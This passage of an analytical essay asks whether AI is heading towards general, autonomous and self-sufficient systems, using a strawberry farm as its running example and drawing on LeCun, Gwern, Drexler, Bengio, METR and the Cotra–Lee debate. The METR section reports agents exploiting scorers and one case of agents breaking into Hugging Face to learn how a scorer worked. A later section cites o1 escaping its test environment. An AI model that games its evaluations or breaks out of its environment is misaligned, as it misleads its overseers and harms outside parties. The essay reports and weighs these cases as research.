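Hu and colleagues show that a policy with general pretraining is still not good at fruit picking after 100 demonstrations. A grower who wants oranges picked next season would do better with a specialist system.

### The first-step fallacy

A critic can accept all the progress in these experiments and still deny that it leads towards general intelligence. The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel took this view of machine translation. In a 1960 survey of the field, he gave the example of a boy who finds his toy box in "the pen". Readers know this means a playpen, because a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen. Dictionaries and grammar rules don't contain that sort of knowledge, and Bar-Hillel saw no way to give a program all of it. He also warned that getting a machine to do a task well is a much bigger step than getting it to do the task at all.

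The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus credited Bar-Hillel with identifying the first-step fallacy. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus accused AI researchers of assuming that their work lay on a continuum ending in AI, so that every improvement counted as progress. He quoted his brother Stuart, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing does bring the monkey closer to the moon, but only as far as the top of the tree.

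The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applies the point to newer systems in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first of the four fallacies she identifies in AI research is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. People have described chess computers, quiz-playing programs and language models as steps towards general AI, and in her view the obstacle each time has been common sense. If she is right, a strawberry-picking robot that improves from picking 74% of the ripe fruit to 99% gets better at its task without getting closer to general intelligence.

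One reply is based on language models. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text. After seeing a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, although nobody had trained it separately for each task. Later models also got good at puzzles much like Bar-Hillel's, in which the meaning of a pronoun depends on knowledge of the world. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) conceded this in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, named after the best-known set of these puzzles, but denied that high scores proved the models had common sense.

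Broad training can therefore produce many skills at once, as the generality premise requires. But Mitchell is right about part of this history. GPT-3's makers used a different method and much broader data, rather than improving a translation program or a chess computer. Her objection remains strong against the claim that a picker will gradually turn into a general intelligence, but is much weaker against the claim that engineers will put a general model into the picker.

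Pointing out the fallacy also shows only that early success is poor evidence of eventual success. It doesn't show that the goal is out of reach, so a critic who argues that today's general models will not reach it has to say what they lack.

### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, tries to do this. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) reports his view that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has given his reasons in lectures over several years and in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022).

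One reason is that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes (16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes), about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He thinks a machine needs to learn from visual data how the world behaves, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan.

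He has also argued that language models are bound to go wrong in long answers because they produce one token, or piece of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of introducing an error, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37%. But the formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Current models can check and correct their work, and they solve mathematical problems that need long chains of reasoning.

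The argument about physical knowledge holds up better. Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026) survey robot learning in *Toward Unified Robot Learning* and list unfamiliar conditions, transfer between robots and long-range planning among its unsolved problems. They partly blame researchers for developing perception, action and prediction separately. LeCun could fairly say he has long asked for better prediction.

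Yet robotics researchers are already adding some of what LeCun says is missing. π0.7 learns from video and robot movements as well as text, and its image generator predicts what the scene should look like next. LeCun wants models that predict features of a scene more abstract than pixels, so this generator might not impress him, but it did make π0.7 better at folding shirts on the unfamiliar arms.

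LeCun's objection is also compatible with the generality premise. He expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, but by a different method, which he is working on himself. If he is right, the companies that rely on language models are using the wrong method, and general AI will probably take longer.

### Mathematics before strawberries

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to people even though they are very complex. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems hard mostly because people aren't very good at it.

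The gap has since become extreme. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best system scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. In October 2026, the strawberry robots at Tiptree still picked more slowly than people.

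The same contrast shows up within a single model. When Wang and colleagues used Astra to operate a simulated two-armed robot on 42 tasks from a benchmark called RoboDojo, it succeeded in 54.8% of its runs. It stacked blocks in all five attempts and fastened screws in four of five, but it folded clothes in only one of five and failed every attempt to make toast.

Data may explain as much of this as evolution does. The internet holds an enormous amount of text, including mathematics, while companies have to record robot movements one attempt at a time. A computer can also check many mathematical answers instantly, but a robot has to wait to find out whether the berry came off the stem. If these are the main causes, shared data from many robots and better simulators could narrow the gap, though physical limits on robot hands would remain.

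On this evidence, the example of a picker whose successors end up doing the farm's accounts probably has the order wrong. Language models can already do much of the bookkeeping, and picking may be one of the last farm jobs they learn. The robot's general abilities would then come from models developed outside the farm, such as a policy like π0.7 or a language model that writes programs for the robot.

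In this form the argument avoids the weakness in Musk's example, but it also has less to do with fruit picking. Slow progress in strawberry picking is weak evidence of how close general AI is, because the most capable systems may be working on mathematics and software long before they can pick fruit. People who watch farm robots for signs of the danger could therefore miss it.

General models also somewhat weaken the economic limit on a better picker. No grower would pay to develop a robot that understands contract law or chemistry, but one who buys a robot with a general model inside may get such knowledge anyway, because other customers paid for it or because it was already in the text the model learned from. This is a small concern for now, because π0.7's language model is tiny compared with those of the leading systems, and no one has yet shown that a general policy can pick fruit on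 a working farm.

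## From tools to agents

A general model can be very capable and still do only what someone asks. π0.7 folds a shirt when told to and then stops. According to the autonomy premise, people will give such systems longer jobs and check them less often, until the systems choose most of the steps themselves. The alternative is tool AI, which answers a question or performs a bounded task on request and leaves the decisions to people.

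### Three orders on a strawberry farm

Suppose a grower replaces the farm's system every few years and gives each new one a bigger job.

| Order | New decisions | Planning | New permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick this row" | Which berries are ripe, which to pick next | Arm movements over a few seconds | One arm, its camera and a tray |
| "Manage the harvest" | Which rows to pick today, when to stop for rain, when to call a mechanic | Robots, staff and cold storage over several weeks | The whole fleet, the work rota, messages to staff and hauliers |
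| "Run the farm at a profit" | What to plant, whom to hire, which buyers to supply, how much risk to take | Several seasons | The bank account, contracts, purchases of machines and software |

A row runs out of ripe berries and a harvest ends in the autumn, but a farm could always make more money, so the last order is never finished. It is much closer to Musk's "open-ended utility function" than the apple robot's goal, which is met once the orchard is empty. It also comes with permissions that lead to further permissions, since a system with a bank account can pay a contractor for work it can't do, or buy a better model than the one it runs on.

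A system can become better at planning without being allowed to do more on its own, though. A harvest planner could print tomorrow's schedule and wait for a person to approve it. Even the profit-seeking system could have a spending limit and instructions that expire in October. The autonomy premise depends on whether growers have good reasons to remove such checks.

### The cost of asking first

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that tool AIs will tend to be developed into agents. Branwen is answering Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea of tool AI in the early 2010s and took Google Maps as his model. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both calculate which action scores highest, but the tool then displays that action, while the agent carries it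 out. He thought programmers could almost always keep calculating the best action separate from carrying it out.

Gwern expects buyers to join them, because a person in the middle slows everything down. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and machines do the rest k times faster than before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

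1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

With h = 0.5, that factor never reaches 2, however large k becomes. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. A rival program without an overseer could run many times faster.

Fruit picking has the same problem. Eight robots that each make 600 picks an hour make 4,800 in total. If a person needs three seconds to approve each pick, approving an hour's picks takes four hours. The grower would need four people to supervise machines that one operator could otherwise manage.

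The human check may also become less valuable over time. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

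Gwern accepts that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. *Tools want to become agents* describes another source of this pressure. When someone asks a planning tool how best to use the available resources, those resources include the tool itself, which is especially useful. A harvest planner might correctly report that the cheapest plan is to let the planner dispatch the robots. The grower can refuse, but now knows how much more the alternative would cost.

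### Learning by choosing

Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent, because a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. He concludes that agents would eventually outperform tools even at giving advice.

Suppose a program has to learn how red a berry must be to count as ripe, on a scale from 0 to 1. If people label randomly chosen berries for it, its error after n labels is roughly proportional to 1/n, so it needs about 1,000 labels to be accurate to 0.001. If it can choose which berry is labelled next, it can pick one in the middle of the remaining range and halve that range each time, so it needs only ten labels (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Real problems rarely have such a neat structure. For adaptive experiments, Gwern mentions possible gains of 50% or more over naive designs, which is useful but much smaller than the gain in this example.

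Some skills may be almost impossible to learn without acting. Recordings of random arm movements would contain hardly any successful grasps, so a program that only studied them would have little to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by studying human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

But many of Gwern's examples concern choices inside the training process, such as which photographs to study, how fast to adjust the network or how long to compute. A program can make these choices without access to the farm's bank account. A company can let a training program choose its own data, then freeze the resulting model and sell it as a tool. His argument about learning is therefore much stronger for agency during development than for agency on the farm.

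### Superintelligence as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, based an account of superintelligence on separating development from use. He calls it Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Drexler's standard example is translation. An excellent translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still only turn one text into another.

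The collection becomes general because some of its services build new services. Suppose a grower wants to predict mildew and no suitable program exists. One service interprets the request and asks for any missing details, others design, train and test a predictor, and another monitors it in use. The finished predictor can't build AI, and the services that built it need no goals related to the crop. Repeated often enough, this process could cover every task people want done without any single system having all the skills or a lasting goal.

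Drexler's model allows an intelligence explosion, but he denies only that an agent has to drive it. He expects AI to automate human tasks step by step, including the tasks that make up AI research. Better algorithms would then help to find still better ones. He thinks this could happen fast and with little human oversight, because a new algorithm doesn't affect the outside world until someone puts it into a product.

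He also denies that stronger optimisation makes systems stray from their tasks. Developers select components for speed and low cost, so a well-optimised component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This seems right for a mildew predictor, but it is less reassuring for a service whose task is to make money, because that task involves thinking about the wider world.

His best answer to Gwern's point about speed is to distinguish tactical from strategic decisions. Competition favours machine control when seconds matter, as in trading or missile defence, but strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and a system that could make them well could equally suggest good options to a person. Approving every pick would take four people, while approving a sales contract once a season takes an afternoon. The pressure to remove human approval is therefore greatest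 for instructions like "pick this row", where the system can do the least harm, and smallest for instructions like "run the farm at a profit".

Managing the harvest falls between these two cases. The system might make a hundred small decisions a day, such as moving a robot, calling a mechanic or delaying a lorry. A person could approve each one, but that would take up most of the time the grower had hoped to save.

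### When services combine

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo presents Drexler with the dilemma that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly, and Ngo uses his own essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, so he doesn't see how one service could have done the understanding and another the writing.

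Rohin Shah's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a summary of the report with his comments, draws a related objection from the history of machine learning, where systems trained on a whole task have repeatedly beaten systems that engineers assembled from separate parts. Robotics may be going the same way, from the orchard robots' separate programs to single models such as π0.7. Shah expected services to arrive before a unified agent, but he expected the agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

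General-purpose models have since weakened the case for specialised services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that the cost argument for a general robot policy also applies to services, and that only a few firms can afford to train the best models, so a flaw in one model could spread to services throughout the economy. Some specialisation remains, because a small model for one job is cheaper to run.

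Drexler revised his view after four years in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He writes that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still sees no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent is worth more than a group of task-focused ones, but concedes that general agents now look easier to build than he had thought and that "their development seems likely".

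Agency might also arise from the services themselves. Ngo points out that something has to combine them to do a new kind of job. This overseer would need broad knowledge of the world, and enough time to carry out complex plans and monitor the results. If it also had a goal, it could pursue that goal using all the other services. On a farm, separate services for pricing, hiring and scheduling might each be harmless, but a service that directs them to raise profits is hard to distinguish from an agent. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services as well, which again raises the question of whether a divided system can compete.

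Drexler doesn't claim that his design prevents this. He writes in his 2019 report that there is no sharp boundary between services and agents, that linked services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and that people might deliberately build systems to make as much money as possible. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai suggests a simpler way this could happen. Someone could remove the part of a planning service that explains its plans to people and send the plans straight to machines.

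Current systems provide some support for both sides. In *Import AI 441*, Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as many interacting services. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler observes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that so-called agentic workflows organise task-focused behaviour. Wang and colleagues' simulated robots have this structure, but the language model that directs their skills is a small version of Ngo's overseer.

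Bounded work may not require many services. A critic of Drexler's later essay *The Open Agency Model* asks what would stop people from giving a single agent limits on time and money. This would work as long as the agent respects the limits. A grower could use one system to manage one harvest on a fixed budget, and get most of the benefit without giving the order about profit.

### An AI that only explains

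Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, wants to separate intelligence from agency more completely. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest making agents safer by, among other things, limiting their knowledge, range of actions and planning horizon. Strawberry robots already have all three limits. For systems that need to know a great deal, they propose a design called Scientist AI, which is trained to explain the world instead of acting in it.

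It has a world model that produces theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. The system keeps several theories in play and weights each by its probability:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose a grower asks whether a new spray will harm the pickers. Under one theory, which has a 90% probability of being correct, the chance of harm is 1%. Under a rival theory, which has a 10% probability, the chance is 40%. The combined chance is 4.9% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.4), but a system that used only the more likely theory would answer 1%.

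A forecast can also change what it predicts. If every grower reads that strawberry prices will collapse next week, they may all sell today and cause the collapse. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system answer some questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. The system should then gain nothing by choosing an answer for its effect on people.

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes three uses for Scientist AI. It could help researchers form hypotheses and design experiments, help people build more capable AI safely, and act as a guardrail on agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high. The paper also claims that more computing power would make the system safer, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation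 brings the system closer to it. Scientist AI is still a research plan, so nobody yet knows how close a real training run would get to that solution.

Gwern's arguments count against the plan as a replacement for agents. Good advice about when to pick doesn't get the berries into trays, and a person who carries out all of it is again the slow step. An honest question-answering system could also help someone who means harm. And it would be easy to turn into an agent, because a short program could query it for the action most likely to raise the farm's profits, carry out that action and repeat. Bengio and colleagues have defences for the system itself but can't control every program that someone connects to it.

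The guardrail avoids the problem of speed if it can check actions quickly, but it needs careful limits. If it allowed each action a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm, and an agent took 10,000 independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one serious harm would be 63%. The guardrail would therefore have to judge whole sequences of actions, which is harder. Companies would also have to install it and accept losing business when it blocked profitable actions. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that some operators may deliberately release dangerous agents, which a voluntary guardrail would not prevent.

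### How long a job an agent can finish

The research organisation METR measures how far autonomy has come. It takes a set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds out how long each takes a skilled person. Agents then attempt the same tasks without help. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The hours are human hours, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may finish such a task in far less time.

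METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, about 90 times as long. By its figures, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) introduced a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found a longer doubling time of 4.2 months for horizons measured at 80% success.

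In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May, METR lists Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon as 16 hours or more. METR can't be more precise because its test set has too few long tasks, and it calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. Its tracker showed nothing newer at the start of September, so there is no figure for GPT-6 Astra.

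A 50% success rate is also a low standard for most work. If β is 1, an agent with a 320-minute horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 80-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes. The curve may not be accurate so far from the 50% point, but it shows why a long horizon doesn't mean a grower could leave an agent alone all day. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, while a harvest manager has to deal with rain and absent staff.

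Cheating makes the numbers harder to interpret. An agent can sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. If an agent completes four of ten long tasks honestly and two more by cheating, its success rate is 40% or 60%, depending on whether testers count the cheating as success. With so few long tasks, that choice can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Cheating in evaluations has also had real consequences. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test had broken into the company Hugging Face, apparently in large part to understand how the scorer worked.

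### What companies have delegated

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. However, the share reporting any effect on operating earnings stayed at 37%. Adoption figures also group agents that draft replies for approval with agents that send them.

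Figures on how much supervision agents need are rarer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks at OpenAI. This probably describes agents at work better than METR's horizons, which measure what agents can do alone. Companies already find it worthwhile to give an agent several hours of work, but they keep someone available to step in.

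Farming is further behind. Zhu and colleagues' apple robot follows only the first of the grower's three orders, and still needs an operator.

### Does useful work require an agent?

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that developers may get agents even if they don't set out to build them, because training a system to be more effective also makes it more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence that training can produce unexpected initiative, but weaker evidence of a lasting goal, since o1 was still working on its assigned task.

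Some useful work requires a little agency. A robot can't pick fruit at a reasonable speed if a person approves each movement, so it has to choose and carry out its own actions for a few seconds at a time. Managing a harvest doesn't strictly require more agency than that, but more would be very useful, because every decision the system makes alone saves someone's time. The commercial pressure Gwern describes therefore applies to this work, and the growth in the time horizons METR measures suggests that agents will be able to do more of it.

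The case is weakest for an agent that runs the farm indefinitely for profit. Its most important decisions are infrequent, so a grower loses little by keeping the right to approve them. That could change if the system's advice became so good that the grower always approved it, because approval would then be a formality that takes time. Ngo makes the same point about a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy.

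The autonomy premise is therefore likely to hold in the sense that AI systems will do longer jobs with less supervision. Useful labour doesn't require systems with open-ended goals of their own. Some people will probably build such systems anyway, as Drexler expects, because a general model that can manage a harvest needs only a different instruction and wider permissions to try running the whole farm.

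## Automating physical production, and the tasks that hold it back

An AI that ran a whole strawberry farm would still need people elsewhere to assemble its robots, make its chips and keep the power stations running. According to the acceleration premise, machines will take over this work too, and robots will help make more robots. Some people who have studied the question expect this within about ten years, while others expect it to take fifty, if it happens at all.

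### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

If every farm worker stopped work tomorrow, today's machines would harvest nothing. Ajeya Cotra uses this example on Planned Obsolescence to measure how far an industry can run without people. Removing the people would cut output by 100% in every major sector, as it would have a thousand years ago, before combine harvesters. Cotra expects that losing the machines would cut farm yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

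Cotra defines three milestones. A sector reaches adequacy when its machines can produce something without people, however slowly and badly. It reaches parity when losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only gets in the program's way. Here is how a strawberry farm might pass through them, with invented figures in trays a day:

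| Stage | People and machines | Machines alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Adequacy | 150 | 1 | 8 |
| Parity | 400 | 10 | 8 |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,050 | 8 |

A machine can save a lot of labour and still score zero on this measure. The apple-picking robot needs someone to drive it to the next tree, so without people it would soon have no apples left within reach.

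Adequacy may also be hard to notice. Cotra makes this point about AI research, which she thinks nobody would hand over to systems that could barely do it. The same applies to farms, because no grower would send the staff home to find out whether the machines could produce one tray without them.

### Self-sufficient AI

In an earlier Planned Obsolescence post, from the start of 2026, Cotra describes what adequacy would mean for everything that AI runs on. She calls the result self-sufficient AI, meaning a population of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

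Such a population of AIs would have to maintain the power grid and the data centres just to keep running. To grow, it could at first make its software more efficient and run more copies on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, its robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Over the long run, it would also need new science to find substitutes for materials that ran short.

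Whether AI meets the definition of self-sufficiency depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run a power station isn't self-sufficient if people still run all of them. Cotra thinks AI companies and chipmakers will automate their own operations as soon as they can, and that regulation, habit and physical obstacles will delay them by a couple of years at most.

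She thinks self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Later in 2026, she debated this with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee thinks the chance of it happening within twenty years is under 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

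They disagree mostly about robot bodies and the people who maintain them, and less about intelligence than you might infer from these numbers. Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. He can imagine an AI running a whole society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, and he thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people.

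### Hands and touch

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that their control software is the main problem. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body, especially the hands, which have to grip an object firmly enough to lift it without crushing it.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that engineers lack the touch data to train robots to use their hands skilfully. He notes that machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language relied on data prepared in ways that built on older technology for recording and transmitting sound, pictures or text. Nobody has developed an equivalent technology for touch, so engineers can't yet record what a hand feels, store it and play it back to somebody else.

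Brooks then argues that skilled use of the hands depends on touch. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A human hand has around 17,000 receptors for light pressure, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. Tesla and Figure, which both make humanoid robots, are training them on videos of people at work, which contain no information about touch. Brooks concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

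The match experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the woman had learned to light matches with a sense of touch and then lost it, whereas a robot could learn from the start with other sensors. When a reader raised this in the comments on the essay, Brooks answered that he was criticising training on ordinary video alone. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and far below what factory work requires. His evidence is good against training on video alone but weaker against robots that combine cameras with force sensors, infrared or ultrasound.

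It also fits what general robot policies have done so far. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding a T-shirt needs only an open-and-close gripper accurate to a few centimetres. π0.7's shirt folding is impressive, but it doesn't show that a robot could find a key in a bag by feel.

Much physical work may not need human-like hands anyway. The fruit-picking robots use suction cups, rollers and cutters. Lee suggests that if robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs and still get most jobs done. Brooks himself expects plenty of robots within fifteen years, many of them with wheels and simple grippers, and expects people to go on calling them humanoid. (He has a commercial interest here, since his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots.)

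Brooks also worries that walking robots fall over. If a robot doubles in height and keeps its proportions, its mass goes up eightfold, and so does the energy it needs for the same movements. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. The danger would slow the use of humanoids in homes, hospitals and shared workplaces, but it matters much less in a factory without people.

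### Repairs, know-how and the last 1%

Even robots with good hands would need upkeep. Six years before the debate, Lee wrote about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch. The robots worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he guesses that repairs, the need for human help and thin profit margins held them back. About ten years ago, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had software that handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to fix the remaining failures.

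A human body can work for decades and heals after a small cut. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth buying, however well it works otherwise. This is one reason companies prefer simpler machines. In a job that involves handling boxes, a robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply and reliably than a humanoid, but someone has to bring it the boxes.

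Lee expects automation to continue in this way, with machines doing 95% to 99% of a job and companies hiring people for the rest. Those people have to be where the work is. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be at the mine, and other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors. Cotra asked whether a few thousand people could fill such gaps for an AI civilisation with millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions.

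Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories, because thousands of technicians know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that this knowledge is valuable, so companies will train AI on the technicians' work. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error.

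The profit motive to automate is clear at a factory that makes AI chips, because demand already exceeds what the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can supply. The moderator, Clara Collier, pointed out that it is weaker for the thousands of suppliers that make pumps, pipes and chemicals. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these jobs at about the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. That depends on general robot-control models becoming far more reliable at new tasks than π0.7 is.

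Lee's examples are good evidence that physical automation takes longer than early demonstrations suggest. They are weaker evidence for a delay of fifty years, because engineers solved the problems of delivery robots and driverless taxis at human speed. Cotra expects much more capable AI to do the engineering. She also thinks such an AI might bypass robots and design tiny self-copying machines based on biology. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find some solution, but he thinks developing it could take decades.

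### How long a billion robots would take

Lee estimates that a replacement for human labour would require between 100 million and a billion robots. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoids this year, roughly the current rate according to Cotra, and double their output every year. The total made after n years is

10,000 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

This reaches 100 million after about 13 years and a billion after about 17. The result depends heavily on how fast output doubles:

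| Output doubles every | Years to 100 million | Years to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 9 |
| 1 year | 13 | 17 |
| 2 years | 24 | 31 |
| 3 years | 34 | 44 |

Yearly doubling is close to Lee's view, since he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to robots on this scale. He thinks those years haven't begun, because no prototype is good enough yet, while on Cotra's view they may have. Even so, ten years of yearly doubling would produce only about 10 million humanoids. Her ten-year forecast therefore requires faster growth, fewer robots, a lot of help from specialised machines, or the biological shortcut.

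These totals also include robots that have broken down. If output doubles every year and each robot lasts one year, only about half of the robots ever made still work, which delays each target by about a year. If each lasts a week, fewer than 800,000 of the 41 million made in year 13 are working at any time, and reaching 100 million working robots takes six or seven more years of doubling.

Breakdowns matter even more once output stops growing. To keep a billion robots working, factories would have to make 200 million replacements a year if each robot lasted five years, or a billion if each lasted one year.

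### Factories that build factories

The doubling of output in the robot count above is an assumption. In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) of the institute Forethought try to work out how fast output might double if robots did all the work of making robots. They describe a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and they expect it to begin after AI has automated most mental work.

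In the first of their three stages, AI directs human workers. They estimate that better instructions could double what each worker produces, better-run firms could triple output, and office workers who move to manual jobs could double the workforce. Together these changes would increase output about tenfold, and the only new technology they require is smarter software. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. In the third, which is much more speculative, microscopic machines build things far faster than large ones can.

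They estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note mistakenly gives both figures in billions.) If all that output were new equipment, the stock would double in roughly two years, and better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

The other method starts with a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at the level of a highly productive person might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. New factories take time and money to build, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Free mental labour from AI then lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar also write that early doublings would probably take "a few years", which isn't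 entirely consistent with this result.

Both methods assume that AI can already operate robots as well as people operate their own bodies, which Brooks and Lee doubt. If the $100,000 robot did only an average worker's job during normal hours, it would take two and a half years to pay for itself. If it broke down after a week of working day and night, it would have done about $4,600 of work, so a repair that cost more than that would wipe out the gain.

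Neither method accounts for robots wearing out, which matters more when robots have to build their own replacements. Suppose the number of robots would double every year if none failed, which is a continuous growth rate of 69% a year (ln 2 ≈ 0.69). If robots last two years on average, they fail at a continuous rate of 50% a year, so growth drops to 19% and doubling takes 3.6 years. If they last less than about 17 months on average, they fail faster than they can replace themselves. Lee's point about elbow motors is therefore relevant to whether an industrial explosion happens at all, as well as how fast it goes.

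Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to speed up because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. They guess that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the cost of building a robot halved, and the growth rate would then double. With a middle value of three, an initial doubling time of one year and no wear, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the next three nine months. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million would then take under six years instead of 13.

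If this continued, an infinite number of doublings would fit into six years, so there must be a limit. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate it. They suggest that robot doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson also discusses the case for weekly doubling in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with the philosopher Will MacAskill.

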